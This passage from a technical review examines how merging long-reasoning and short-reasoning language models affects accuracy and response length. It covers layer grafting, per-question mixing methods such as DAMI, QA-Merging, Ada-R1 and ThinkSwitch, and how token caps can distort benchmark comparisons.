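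The team then copied the reasoning-trained model's weights for that block into the instruction-tuned model and left the rest unchanged. This is a merge with a layer weight of 1 inside the block and 0 outside. Average accuracy rose by 3.2 points on the 87 problems, 4.2 on AIME 2024 and 5.1 on AIME 2025. For comparison, the team copied blocks of the same size from other positions. Blocks that overlapped more with the chosen one produced larger gains, and blocks with no overlap lowered accuracy on average.

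The chosen block beat the average of the other positions in all 18 combinations of model and test, although the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in only eight. The advantage was 8 to 15 points for the 3-billion-parameter Ministral model, but less than one point for the Llama model on AIME. On the 413 MATH500 problems not used to choose the blocks, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 3.6 points in five of the six models and fell by one point in the sixth.

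In these experiments, a layer's displacement was practically unrelated to the relative size of its weight change, with a median correlation of −0.014 across twelve comparisons. Lee and colleagues also tried blocks centred on the largest weight changes, but the blocks chosen by displacement had higher average accuracy in all 18 combinations. A map of how far the weights moved, such as the one in the DAMI paper, is therefore a poor guide to which layers to transfer.

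However, the block's location often changes with the problems used to find it. When the team repeated the analysis with AIME 2024 problems, the new block overlapped the original one in only two of the six sets. With AIME 2025 problems, it overlapped in none. Grafting the AIME-based blocks also worked less well, even on AIME. Lee and colleagues note that the reasoning-trained models were less accurate on those problems, so the activations may have been a worse guide. Or different problems may depend on different layers. In either case, the method finds layers that are useful to transfer, but other layers may be useful too.

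The team also followed one model, OLMo 3 7B, through its reasoning training, because its developers published intermediate versions. The change affected layers 8 to 14, in the second quarter of the network. It appeared first in layers 12 and 13, within 1,000 training steps, and was nearly complete by step 12,000. AIME accuracy then rose another 13 to 18 points, with no lasting further change in those layers. So some of what the model learned was either outside those layers or not captured by this measure.

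Grafts of the chosen block produced longer responses on average than grafts from elsewhere, which is discouraging for shortening reasoning. The layers that improved accuracy also seem to account for some of the length. But the extra length doesn't fully explain the gains. When the team made five unmodified models continue past the point where they would have stopped, four still scored lower on AIME than the versions with grafts, in some cases with longer responses. If one set of layers improved accuracy and another added unnecessary text, a merge could take only the first. Lee and colleagues didn't find such a separation, but they weren't looking for one, and they never tried to shorten a reasoning-trained model.

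### Where models form abstractions

Other research looks for the layers that do the reasoning in an ordinary model, before any training for long chains of thought. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, argue that reasoning happens mainly in the middle layers. One of their tests uses simple patterns such as ABBA, which can appear as "cat dog dog cat" or "oil pig pig oil". They trained a classifier to recognise the pattern from a layer's output on one set of words, then tested it on the other set. It worked best in middle layers, where a second classifier had more trouble identifying the word itself. These layers therefore seem to represent the pattern more clearly than other layers do, and the specific words less clearly.

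The team also skipped layers one at a time and measured how much the computation in later layers changed. Skipping middle layers changed it the most. In Google's Gemma3-12B-IT, they removed attention heads in order of how strongly each seemed to combine information. Accuracy fell the most when they removed the strongest combiners first, moderately when they removed random heads, and the least when they removed heads that mostly pass information on. The overall pattern was the same in five models from the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma families.

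This partly agrees with the Hong Kong table, where the middle third is the most useful single block. But Zhang and colleagues studied short problems, mostly with pretrained models, and analyzed heads on ten GSM8K questions. They show where a model forms abstract rules. A long-reasoning model may form them in the same layers and differ from its short-reasoning relative elsewhere, for instance in the layers that determine whether it checks an answer or stops.

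### Do pretrained models already know the steps?

If a pretrained model can already check its work, backtrack and set subgoals, training for long reasoning may mostly teach it when to do these things. The changes would then act more like a switch for abilities spread throughout the network, and no block of layers would contain long reasoning itself. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this idea on nine pairs of pretrained and long-reasoning models.

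They first sorted sentences from the long-reasoning models' responses into a small number of categories, usually 5 to 15, each corresponding to a type of reasoning step. For each category, they trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes the pretrained model towards that kind of step when added to its activations. The pretrained model then solved problems with help from the long-reasoning one:

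1. Both models predict the next token. If they agree, the program writes it.
2. If they disagree, the long-reasoning model's activations determine which category of step comes next.
3. The program adds the matching vector to the pretrained model's activations, about 37% of the way through the network, and the pretrained model writes the token.

The weights of the pretrained model never change. The measure of success is how much of the accuracy gap the steering closes:

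gap recovered = (steered accuracy − pretrained accuracy) / (long-reasoning accuracy − pretrained accuracy)

The results depended heavily on how developers had trained the long-reasoning model. The table compares three models built on Qwen2.5-32B and one smaller model that also appears in the merging studies. The accuracy column gives the scores of the pretrained, steered and long-reasoning models, in that order.

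| Long-reasoning model | Training | GSM8K accuracy | Gap recovered, GSM8K | Gap recovered, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 69.5, 95.5, 97.2 | 94% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 69.4, 78.4, 97.6 | 32% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 69.7, 77.9, 97.9 | 29% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distillation | 74.0, 73.5, 90.8 | −3% | 6% |

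On three mathematics tests, steering recovered an average of 76% of the gap for the four models trained with reinforcement learning. The abstract gives 11% for distilled models, but the published results match that figure only if QwQ-32B is included. The four distilled models alone average about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation also teaches new ones.

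Control experiments support the first part of this conclusion. When random vectors of the same length replaced the trained ones, the steered model did worse than the pretrained model without steering. When the vectors were the trained ones but the category was picked at random each time, it recovered only 20% to 28% of the gap. Steering also affected few tokens, around 5% to 12% for the models trained with reinforcement learning.

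The title still claims somewhat more than the experiment shows. The long-reasoning model runs alongside the pretrained one throughout and determines when to steer, which vector to use and, through the training of the vectors, how strongly to apply it. Those decisions may include much of the reasoning. Responses also had a limit of 2,048 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about chains of 20,000. For the distilled models, Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that low recovery could mean either that training created new mechanisms or that their method failed to find good vectors.

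In the steering experiments, adding vectors at a single depth was enough to change how the pretrained model reasoned, but the effect still depended on all the later layers. The layers where a behaviour can be triggered are therefore not necessarily the ones that carry it out. Merging layers 12 to 35 of Qwen3-4B could work the same way, with the merged layers starting a check and the rest of the network contributing to it. The steering depth of 37% isn't evidence of where the reasoning happens either, because the team took it from earlier work and didn't compare layers in this study.

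Second, the answer may differ between the two main families of model pairs. Steering recovers little for DeepSeek's distilled models, while the training of the Qwen3-4B specialists is mostly unknown. If distillation builds new mechanisms and reinforcement learning mostly changes when the model uses existing ones, a layer map from one family may be wrong for the other.

### What a layer-range test can establish

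The Hong Kong test is better evidence of where long reasoning sits than a map of distances or sensitivity, because it changes the layers and measures what happens. But it covers only one pair of models, one value of λ and 30 problems. Its 12-layer blocks are also coarse, so the results would look the same if all the useful changes in the middle third were in layers 12 to 15.

The think-tag rate is another weakness, because it misses long reasoning that ends without the tag, as in the IFEval example at λ = 0.4. Something similar may have happened with the first third, whose responses contain no tags but are the longest in the table. Only reading them would show whether they contain reasoning or repetition. The drop to 0.68% without the feed-forward weights could also partly reflect a model that reasons but doesn't close its reasoning properly.

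A third problem is that putting layers from one model next to layers from another can cause damage unrelated to what those layers contain. Lee and colleagues' control grafts suggest how much. When they copied a block that didn't overlap the chosen one, the models still solved only 82% of the problems they had solved before, compared with 92% when they copied the chosen block. For the Llama model, the figures were 56% and 80%. Merging only the first third of Qwen3-4B may therefore look harmful because of the mismatch at layer 12, where merged layers meet unmerged ones.

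Mathematics tests are especially sensitive to such damage. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) tested the effects of skipping layers, reversing their order or running them in parallel, without further training. For most of these changes, scores fell fastest on mathematical and abstract reasoning, and more slowly on tests of common sense. A low AIME score after a partial merge can therefore mean that the merge disrupted the network in general. Researchers can check for this by adding random changes of the same size to the same layers. If accuracy falls as much as it does with the real merge, the fall is not evidence of where long reasoning sits.

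The most useful missing experiment is the reverse swap, starting from the long-reasoning model and replacing one block at a time with the Instruct model's weights. This would test whether long reasoning needs a given block, whereas putting that block into the Instruct model tests whether it is enough to produce long reasoning. A block can be sufficient but not necessary, or necessary but not sufficient, especially when the layers depend on each other as strongly as they do here.

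Two rows of the Hong Kong table approximate this experiment, but they start from the full merge at λ = 0.8 instead of the long-reasoning model. Resetting the first third of the layers to the Instruct model's weights cuts response length by 25% and accuracy by 11 points. Resetting the last third lowers accuracy by 21 points and makes responses 3% longer. The study has no result for resetting only the middle third. That merge would show whether the first and last thirds can produce long reasoning without the middle layers, and testing it at 64 attempts per problem would take no more work than any other row in the table.

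## Matching the amount of reasoning to the question

A merged model with fixed weights applies the same mix to every question. In the DAMI tests on Qwen3-4B, a mixing weight of 0.3 was enough for GSM8K's grade-school problems, where the merge scored 94.0% with 383 tokens per response. Raising the weight to 0.7 added only 1.4 points and more than tripled the length. On AIME 2025, the same increase added 23 points. With a fixed mix, anyone who expects both kinds of question must either use unnecessary tokens on the easy ones or lose accuracy on the hard ones.

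Luo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Ada-R1*, measured how often long reasoning helps. They took 2,500 problems from GSM8K, MATH and AIME and had long-reasoning and short-reasoning versions of DeepSeek's 7B distilled model answer each one 12 times. Among the problems that either version ever solved, nearly half showed no gain from long reasoning, and on some it lowered accuracy. The gains were mostly on hard problems. *QFFT, Question-Free Fine-Tuning for Adaptive Reasoning* (2025) reports the same pattern.

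Setting the mix of models separately for each input predates long-to-short merging. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Twin-Merging* that one fixed merge is too inflexible for varied test data. *DaWin* sets an interpolation weight for each test example using the entropy of each model's predictions, which measures that model's uncertainty. DAMI applies per-input mixing to reasoning length.

### Choosing λ with a trained scorer

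DAMI builds a new merged model for each question by ordinary interpolation, so the difficulty is in choosing λ before the answer begins. Yang and colleagues propose two ways to do it. The first, DAMI-Pref, trains a small model to score mixing weights:

1. Take about 1,000 questions of varying difficulty from DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems separate from the tests.
2. Answer each question several times with merges at several values of λ. Record the accuracy and average length for each value.
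3. Compare the mixing weights in pairs. Prefer the more accurate one if the gap is larger than a small tolerance, and otherwise prefer the one with shorter responses.
4. Train the scorer R to give the preferred mixing weight a higher score than the rejected one.
5. For a new question, score every candidate λ and merge the models at the best one.

The training loss for a question q is

loss = −log σ(R(q, preferred λ) − R(q, rejected λ))

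where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The loss is small when the preferred mixing weight has a much higher score.

The team also tried predicting λ directly. The target for each question was the lowest mixing weight that reached the highest accuracy, so a single lucky answer could change it. This version averaged 83.3% on the Qwen3-4B tests, compared with 91.6% for the preference version. It needed 4,000 training questions to beat the long-reasoning model, while the preference version was close to its own best with 1,000.

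### Choosing λ from the models' confidence

DAMI-Conf needs no training. It makes both parents answer immediately, by adding "Final answer is:" and the opening of an answer box after the question. The confidence C of each parent is the geometric mean of the highest token probability at each position of that forced answer:

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Two signals come from the parents' confidence:

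ambiguity = 1 − (C_short + C_long)/2

disagreement = |C_short − C_long|

Their sum S determines the mixing weight:

λ = σ((S − 0.3)/0.3)

Suppose the short-reasoning model's forced answer to a hard question has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. Its confidence is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Here is the rest of the calculation, next to an easy question:

| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
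| Short-reasoning model's confidence | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Long-reasoning model's confidence | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| Ambiguity | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Disagreement | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| S | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| λ | 0.30 | 0.79 |

With these settings λ can't go below 0.27, even if both models are certain, so DAMI-Conf never uses the short-reasoning model on its own. Oddly, λ can also rise when the short-reasoning model becomes more confident. If both models have a confidence of 0.5, λ is 0.66, but if the short-reasoning model becomes completely certain and the other stays at 0.5, λ rises to 0.82. Yang and colleagues justify this by treating a large gap in confidence as a sign that the models approach the question differently. A more serious risk is that both models are confident in a wrong guess, because the question then gets very little reasoning.

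The comparison between the models seems to matter. Average accuracy fell from 90.7% to 84.5% when the team used only the long-reasoning model's confidence, to 86.9% without the disagreement term, and to 88.8% without the ambiguity term. It is puzzling that removing the disagreement term also raised the average length slightly, from 7,920 to 8,154 tokens. If the other settings stay the same, removing that term can only lower λ, and a lower λ usually shortened responses in this team's tests.

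### What DAMI gains on Qwen3-4B

Yang and colleagues tested five sets of mathematics problems: GSM8K, MATH500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, a 40-problem competition that is easier than AIME. They report the relative length below, which is the average of the five tests' percentages. The average number of tokens is calculated here from their results.

| Method | Average accuracy | Length relative to long-reasoning model | Average tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy |
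|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-reasoning model | 88.2 | 100% | 11,967 | 71.7 |
| Fixed λ = 0.7 | 89.9 | 73% | 8,684 | 75.0 |
| Early stopping (DEER) | 90.2 | 87% | 10,924 | 76.7 |
| Routing between the two models | 88.2 | 81% | 11,423 | 73.3 |
| DAMI with λ from a prompt | 88.2 | 54% | 6,446 | 75.0 |
| DAMI-Pref | 91.6 | 71% | 9,186 | 83.3 |
| DAMI-Conf | 90.7 | 60% | 7,920 | 79.2 |

DAMI-Pref is the most accurate, and DAMI-Conf saves more tokens. Both use more reasoning on the questions where it helps. With DAMI-Pref, 25% of responses on GSM8K contain explicit thinking, compared with 92% on AIME 2025. With a fixed λ of 0.7, nearly all responses contain it on every test.

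Whether DAMI-Pref's responses are shorter than those of the fixed merge at λ = 0.7 depends on how the lengths are averaged. They are slightly shorter by the team's measure, but they average 6% more tokens per question when each test counts equally. DAMI-Pref uses a few hundred fewer tokens on each GSM8K question and over a thousand more on each AIME question. That is a sensible use of tokens, but the total number depends on how many questions of each kind users ask.

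The accuracy gain over λ = 0.7 comes entirely from AIME and may be partly chance. Yang and colleagues describe eight attempts per AIME question, but their appendix gives four for the same scores. Four is more likely, because every AIME score is a multiple of 1/120, which fits four attempts at 30 problems. DAMI-Pref's lead on AIME 2025 is then 10 correct responses out of 120, or 8.3 points, and the sampling error on that difference is about 5 points. The long-reasoning model's 71.7% on AIME 2025 also looks low, since it scored 80.4% over 64 attempts in the Hong Kong study. With the higher score, its average would be 89.9%, and DAMI-Pref's lead over it would shrink from 3.4 points to 1.7.

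Routing sends each question to one of the unmerged parents. Here a prompt makes the choice, so DAMI-Pref's trained scorer had an advantage. The prompt-based version of DAMI is a fairer comparison. It prompts the short-reasoning model to rate the question's difficulty and converts the rating into λ. Both methods average 88.2%, but DAMI uses little more than half as many tokens as routing. Using intermediate mixes seems to help a lot, at least when the difficulty estimate is rough. Prompting did badly for both methods on the DeepSeek-R1 7B pair, whose short-reasoning model follows instructions poorly.

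Much of the benefit may come from telling easy tests apart from hard ones, which doesn't require a separate λ for every question. Based on the team's fixed-mix results, using λ = 0.3 for GSM8K and MATH500 and λ = 0.7 for the other three tests would average 89.4% accuracy with 7,979 tokens. DAMI-Conf is 1.3 points more accurate at nearly the same length. The two-value rule was chosen with hindsight, but an application that already separates simple requests from difficult ones could use it with two ordinary merged models.

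Yang and colleagues also applied DAMI-Conf to Qwen3-VL-8B, which handles images and video. It scored 2.5 points higher than the long-reasoning model on five video tests and 1.6 points higher on four image tests. They don't report response lengths for these tests, so it's unclear whether the method also shortened responses.

### The cost of a new model for every question

Merging takes about 5.3 seconds if the program has to load the parent models from storage, and under one second if both are already in GPU memory. On MATH500, DAMI-Pref was still 1.46 times as fast overall as the long-reasoning model, and DAMI-Conf was 1.86 times as fast. The time saved is smaller on easy questions. DAMI-Pref saves 667 tokens on an average GSM8K problem, which would take under seven seconds to generate at 100 tokens per second, so loading the parents each time would use up most of the time saved.

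At two bytes per weight, a 4-billion-weight model takes about 8 GB, so keeping two parents and a merged model in memory takes about 24 GB before the server stores any text.

The DAMI paper doesn't discuss batching, which is probably the larger problem for a busy service. As with ORCA, questions that need different mixes can't share a batch in the usual way. One solution is to round λ to three or four values and keep a finished merge for each. Another relies on the fact that, for a single matrix, mixing the weights and mixing the outputs give the same result:

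(λ × long + (1 − λ) × short) × input = λ × (long × input) + (1 − λ) × (short × input)

A server could run both parents' matrices on the whole batch and mix the results separately for each user after every matrix. That would roughly double the computation per token, cancelling most of DAMI's savings.

### One merged model for easy and hard questions

Zhong, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *QA-Merging*, try to avoid these costs by fitting a single merged model in advance. Its weights stay the same for every question. The aim is for its internal activations to resemble the long-reasoning model's on hard questions and the short-reasoning model's on easy ones. The fitting works as follows:

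1. Draw 128 questions from GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME 2024, and collect 12 responses to each from both parents.
2. Label each question with the parent that answered it correctly more often. If they tie, choose the one with shorter responses.
3. Measure how much the parents' activations differ in each layer, and select the 30% of layers with the largest differences.
4. In those layers, adjust the mix by gradient descent so that the merged model's activations move towards the labelled parent's and away from the other's.
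5. Average the parents' weights in the remaining layers. Then add a correction matrix to each, which brings the activations closer to the parents'.

If h stands for a layer's activations, the loss in step 4 is

loss = |h_merged − h_preferred|² / (number of input tokens) + ω × contrast

contrast = −log [e^(h_merged · h_preferred/τ) / (e^(h_merged · h_preferred/τ) + e^(h_merged · h_other/τ))]

The constant ω sets the weight of the second term, and τ sets how sharply that term separates the two parents. The correction matrices in step 5 don't depend on the question. They combine a correction towards each parent, with 70% of the weight on the long-reasoning parent.

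Step 4 is closer to training than to an ordinary merge. Each weight in the selected layers has its own coefficient for each parent, and the two coefficients don't have to add up to 1, so the method can move almost any weight to almost any value. Zhong and colleagues still report only 20.7 minutes for a 1.5B model, compared with 8 to more than 24 hours for four methods that train the whole model. It's unclear whether this time includes writing the 3,072 responses for the labels.

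The team tested seven benchmarks, the three above plus AIME 2025, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench and GPQA. Each cell gives average accuracy and average tokens.

| Model | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Qwen3-4B pair |
|---|---|---|
| Short-reasoning model | 23.9, 700 | 66.4, 3,884 |
| Long-reasoning model | 44.3, 8,162 | 79.3, 11,566 |
| Plain average | 42.5, 2,559 | 73.5, 6,222 |
| Task arithmetic | 36.0, 2,867 | 74.6, 6,440 |
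| AIM | 42.7, 3,008 | 73.1, 6,103 |
| Ada-R1 | 40.0, 2,703 | 75.5, 6,738 |
| QA-Merging | 44.9, 2,404 | 76.4, 5,959 |

QA-Merging has the best accuracy of all the shortened models at both sizes and the shortest responses of those in the table. It beats the plain average by 2.4 points at 1.5B and 2.9 points at 4B. The comparison doesn't include a fixed λ of 0.7 or 0.8, the best range for Qwen3-4B in other tests. The plain average also does far better here than in the Huawei study. Zhong and colleagues measured 84.5% on GSM8K for the 1.5B merge, while the Huawei study measured only 26.6% for the same merge.

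The results don't show that QA-Merging matches the amount of reasoning to the question. If it did, it should shorten answers to easy questions more than answers to hard ones. The table gives response length for the Qwen3-4B pair as a share of the long-reasoning model's. The shares in the last two rows were calculated from the published token counts.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
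|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMI-Pref | 56% | 65% | 80% | 82% |
| DAMI-Conf | 57% | 44% | 70% | 77% |
| QA-Merging | 71% | 52% | 41% | 42% |
| Plain average, tested by Zhong and colleagues | 72% | 56% | 48% | 42% |

DAMI-Pref shortens reasoning the most on GSM8K and the least on AIME. QA-Merging does the reverse, in almost the same pattern as a plain average, and scores 12.5 points below the long-reasoning model on AIME 2025. QA-Merging may still adapt to difficulty within a test, but Zhong and colleagues don't report which questions received long reasoning.

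The calibration data is another concern, because all three of its sources are also used as tests. At 1.5B, QA-Merging beats the plain average by 8.9 points on AIME 2024, which was one of the sources, but only matches it on AIME 2025, which wasn't. At 4B, its lead is larger on AIME 2025 (10.0 points) than on AIME 2024 (2.3 points). Overlap therefore can't explain all the gains, and some of these differences are probably noise because each test has only 30 problems.

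The 70% saving at 1.5B also needs some caution because it may partly reflect a token cap. On AIME 2024, the long-reasoning model averages 17,465 tokens, while twelve of the thirteen shortened models average between 3,400 and 4,100. Averages that close together suggest that only the shortened models were capped, at about 4,000 tokens, although a few averages on other tests are higher. The saving is 26% on GSM8K and 53% on MATH500, where such a cap would matter less.

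### Training a merged model to choose

Ada-R1 uses the merged model as a starting point for further training. Luo and colleagues made a short-reasoning model by fine-tuning DeepSeek's long-reasoning model on 2,000 short solutions, which kept the two models' weights close and gave them the same chat template. They then interpolated the two models' weights and trained the merged model with DPO on preferred and rejected responses.

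The preferences have two levels, the first to teach the merged model which style suits a problem and the second to teach it to be brief in that style. For each of 2,500 problems, the team sampled 12 responses from each parent. If the long-reasoning parent's accuracy was higher by more than a set margin, its responses were preferred. Otherwise, the short-reasoning parent's were. Within the preferred style, the shortest correct response was preferred to the longest ones.

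The team tested the stages separately at 7B. Each cell gives accuracy and average tokens.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-reasoning model | 88.9, 1,014 | 90.2, 3,534 | 38.3, 11,005 |
| Merge only | 88.4, 236 | 79.4, 916 | 21.7, 9,079 |
| Merge, then fine-tuning on preferred responses | 88.7, 375 | 84.6, 2,314 | 35.8, 11,222 |
| Merge, then preferences between styles | 91.6, 359 | 87.8, 1,565 | 30.8, 9,049 |
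| Merge, then both levels of preferences | 90.3, 260 | 90.2, 1,468 | 35.8, 8,426 |

Merging alone accounts for most of the reduction in response length on GSM8K and MATH500, but it lowers scores by 10.8 points on MATH500 and 16.6 on AIME. Preference training recovers all of the loss on MATH500 and most of it on AIME. On MATH500 it does this by making responses 60% longer than the merged model's, while on AIME responses get slightly shorter.

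Training also changes when the merged model reasons at length. On a sample of MATH problems, the team counted responses with words such as "wait" or "recheck". These words appeared in 98% of the long-reasoning model's responses, 6% of the untrained merge's and 28% of the trained merge's. The trained merge used them more often on harder problems, and its responses without them were 96% accurate. The untrained merge's responses without them were only 81% accurate, so it was often brief on problems that needed more reasoning.

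The experiments don't show how much the merge itself helps, because Luo and colleagues didn't apply the same two-level training to the unmerged long-reasoning model. Their nearest comparison, ordinary DPO that prefers the shortest samples to the longest, cut length by 33% across five tests, while Ada-R1 cut it by 51%. But the two methods differ in their training pairs as well as starting models. A merged model that already produces both styles is plausibly easier to train, because training only has to change how often each appears.

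### Merging around a training run

Merged models can also generate training data. *MI-Distillation* (2026) uses interpolated models as teachers, so that a smaller model learns from responses between the short-reasoning and long-reasoning styles. With QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as parents, TIES produced better teachers than interpolation when the Instruct model had a weight of 0.6 or 0.8, and worse ones at 0.2 and 0.4.

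Merging can also come after training. *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* (2026) adapts reasoning models to tasks such as programming in Rust. For a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, raising the merge ratio from 0 to 0.60 shortened the reasoning from 2,144 to about 1,321 tokens and raised the score on a programming test from 30.6 to 44.2. Over 99% of responses still included reasoning. But the merge ratio changes how well the model adapts to the task and how much it forgets, so the shorter reasoning may not be what improved the score.

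Saini and Pandey (2026), in *ThinkSwitch*, alternate between training and merging, and keep two models throughout. They start from the Qwen3-4B specialists and repeat four steps:

1. The long-reasoning model answers 15 questions.
2. A program deletes the reasoning and keeps the answers.
3. The short-reasoning model trains on those answers, using small add-on matrices.
4. Spherical interpolation (SLERP) between the trained short-reasoning model and the current long-reasoning model gives the next long-reasoning model.

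They ran the loop separately on competition mathematics and on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions. The mathematics training questions came from AIME 2025. The total cost was $2.86.

| Test, 30 questions each | Model | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | Short-reasoning | 10 | 20 |
| AIME 2026 | Long-reasoning | 14 | 22 |
| PubMedQA | Short-reasoning | 13 | 18 |
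| PubMedQA | Long-reasoning | 18 | 25 |

The short-reasoning model trains on answers with the reasoning removed, and interpolation then passes the change on to the long-reasoning model. Removing the reasoning and interpolating both seem necessary. When the short-reasoning model trained on full responses, including the reasoning, both models got worse at once. Without interpolation, the short-reasoning model improved slightly for one round, and then scores fell to nearly zero.

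Saini and Pandey say that interpolation prevents the collapse by keeping the models aligned, but the steps above suggest a different explanation. The short-reasoning model never receives merged weights, so interpolation can affect it only by changing the long-reasoning model, which produces the answers it trains on in the next round. Without interpolation, the long-reasoning model stays the same and presumably gives the same answers when questions are repeated, so the short-reasoning model trains on those answers again and again. With only 15 examples, overfitting could then cause the collapse. Using new questions in each round would test this explanation.

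Repeated interpolation also shrinks the original long-reasoning model's share of the merge. If each merge gives the current long-reasoning model a weight of 0.8, the original's share is about 0.64 after two rounds and 0.33 after five. In the Hong Kong sweep, merges of this pair that gave the long-reasoning model a weight below 0.4 almost never closed their thinking with a tag. Running the loop for many rounds could therefore remove the reasoning style it is supposed to preserve.

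It's also unclear how much of the AIME gain is new ability. The untrained long-reasoning model solved only 47% of the problems (14 of 30), although it scored about 80% on AIME 2025 in the Hong Kong study. The 2026 problems may be harder, but a tight token cap would also lower the score. If there was such a cap, training on bare answers could have helped simply by making responses short enough to finish. Saini and Pandey report neither a cap nor response lengths, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened or whether training saved tokens.

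## Testing a merged model

A token cap can change which of two models looks more accurate, as it may have done in the ThinkSwitch tests. The effect can be large. DeepSeek reports 55.5% on AIME 2024 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the long-reasoning parent in most 7B merges, with a cap of 32,768 tokens. Yang and colleagues measured 43.3%, with responses averaging 17,887 tokens. The Huawei study, which capped long-reasoning models at about 10,000 tokens, measured 23.3%, with responses averaging 8,675 tokens.

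An average that close to the cap suggests that most responses reached it. If the responses to all 23 unsolved problems used the full 10,240 tokens, the seven correct responses averaged about 3,500, a believable length for the easier AIME problems. The cap alone could explain every problem the model missed.

### How a cap changes the comparison

A response that reaches the cap usually has no final answer, so it counts as wrong even if the reasoning was going well. This happens more often to the model that writes more. Here is an invented test with four problems and a cap of 10,000 tokens:

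| | Long-reasoning model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | correct after 6,000 tokens | correct after 4,000 |
| Problem 2 | correct after 12,000 | correct after 8,000 |
| Problem 3 | correct after 18,000 | correct after 14,000 |
| Problem 4 | correct after 25,000 | wrong after 20,000 |
| Result without a cap | 100%, 15,250 tokens | 75%, 11,500 tokens |
| Result with the cap | 25%, 9,000 tokens | 50%, 8,000 tokens |

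The cap reverses the ranking. It also reduces the merge's measured saving from 25% to 11%, because every response longer than 10,000 tokens counts as 10,000.

Fine-tuning can benefit from the cap in the same way. In the Huawei study, DPO training on short answers raised the long-reasoning model's AIME score from 7 problems to 12 and cut its average response length from 8,675 tokens to 7,030. The training may have improved the model's mathematics, but the score could also have risen because more responses finished before the cap.

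The merged models in that study may have had an even lower cap. The setup section gives limits of 8K tokens for short-reasoning models and 10K for long-reasoning models, but none for merges. Nine of the ten 7B merges average between 3,246 and 3,803 tokens on AIME, and the tenth, made by plain averaging, uses 5,965. A cap of 4,096 tokens would explain why methods as different as random dropping and singular value decomposition produced such similar lengths, which they probably would not do without one. Yang and colleagues measured 9,396 tokens and an accuracy of 39.2%, instead of 20.0%, for a task arithmetic merge of the same pair on the same test. If this guess is right, the low cap exaggerated the merges' savings on AIME and lowered their accuracy.

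The best approach is to set the token cap high enough that the long-reasoning parent rarely reaches it, and to record the length and correctness of every response. Testers can then calculate accuracy at any lower cap without new runs, because a response that took 12,000 tokens would have failed at 10,000. If an application limits responses to 10,000 tokens, the model that scores highest at that limit is the best one to use, even if it is the merge and its parent scores higher with a larger cap.

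### The 7B pair with longer responses

Yang and colleagues tested the same parent models as the Huawei researchers, but allowed much longer responses. The averages below cover GSM8K, MATH500, AMC 2023 and both AIME sets. The last two columns give accuracy and average tokens.

| Method | Average accuracy | Length relative to long-reasoning model | Think-tag rate | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
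| Long-reasoning model | 67.3 | 100% | 100 | 87.5, 8,600 | 43.3, 17,887 |
| Task arithmetic | 64.5 | 48% | 93 | 78.1, 4,319 | 39.2, 9,396 |
| TIES | 50.3 | 13% | 0 | 58.1, 1,263 | 16.7, 1,739 |
| Fixed λ = 0.7 | 66.2 | 69% | 79 | 85.0, 4,867 | 36.7, 18,693 |
| Early stopping (DEER) | 67.2 | 67% | 100 | 82.5, 7,398 | 45.0, 13,945 |
| Routing between the parents | 42.0 | 24% | 8 | 50.0, 1,425 | 25.0, 1,875 |
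| DAMI-Conf | 68.9 | 66% | 74 | 87.5, 5,299 | 44.2, 13,835 |
| DAMI-Pref | 69.6 | 71% | 79 | 88.8, 5,819 | 45.0, 14,561 |

Task arithmetic performs fairly well. It beats the long-reasoning model by 1.1 points on GSM8K and 2.8 on MATH500 with less than half the tokens, but scores 9.4 points lower on AMC and about 4 lower on each AIME set. Someone who only needs help with school mathematics could use this merge without any visible loss of accuracy. The average score drops by 2.8 points, which understates the loss on competition problems.

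In the Huawei tests, TIES solved three more AIME 2024 problems than the long-reasoning model, but here it scores 27 points lower. The higher cap gave the long-reasoning model more room, and the two teams probably also built different TIES merges. The merge in this table averages 827 tokens on MATH500, compared with 1,493 in the Huawei tests, and never closes its thinking with a tag.

DAMI-Pref's gains are easier to believe on this pair than on Qwen3-4B, where they came entirely from AIME. Here it beats the long-reasoning model by 2.8 points on GSM8K and 3.4 on MATH500, which have far more questions than AIME. The table lists DAMI-Conf's average as 68.9%, but its five scores average 68.5%, so its lead is a little smaller than shown.

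### Merging compared with early stopping

A merged model should also be compared with methods that don't change the weights. One is DEER, which stops the reasoning early once the model is confident enough in a provisional answer. Four of the DAMI paper's authors also developed DEER, so the paper's comparison of the two methods probably doesn't put DEER at a disadvantage.

On this pair, DEER matches the long-reasoning model's average accuracy with 67% of the tokens. Whether merging works better than DEER depends on the questions. On MATH500, DEER and task arithmetic both score 88.8%, and task arithmetic uses 15% fewer tokens. On AMC and the two AIME sets, DEER is 4 to 6 points more accurate than task arithmetic but uses 42% to 71% more tokens. DAMI-Conf has slightly higher average accuracy than DEER at nearly the same relative length.

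DEER saves less on Qwen3-4B, where a fixed merge at λ = 0.7 was almost as accurate with fewer tokens.

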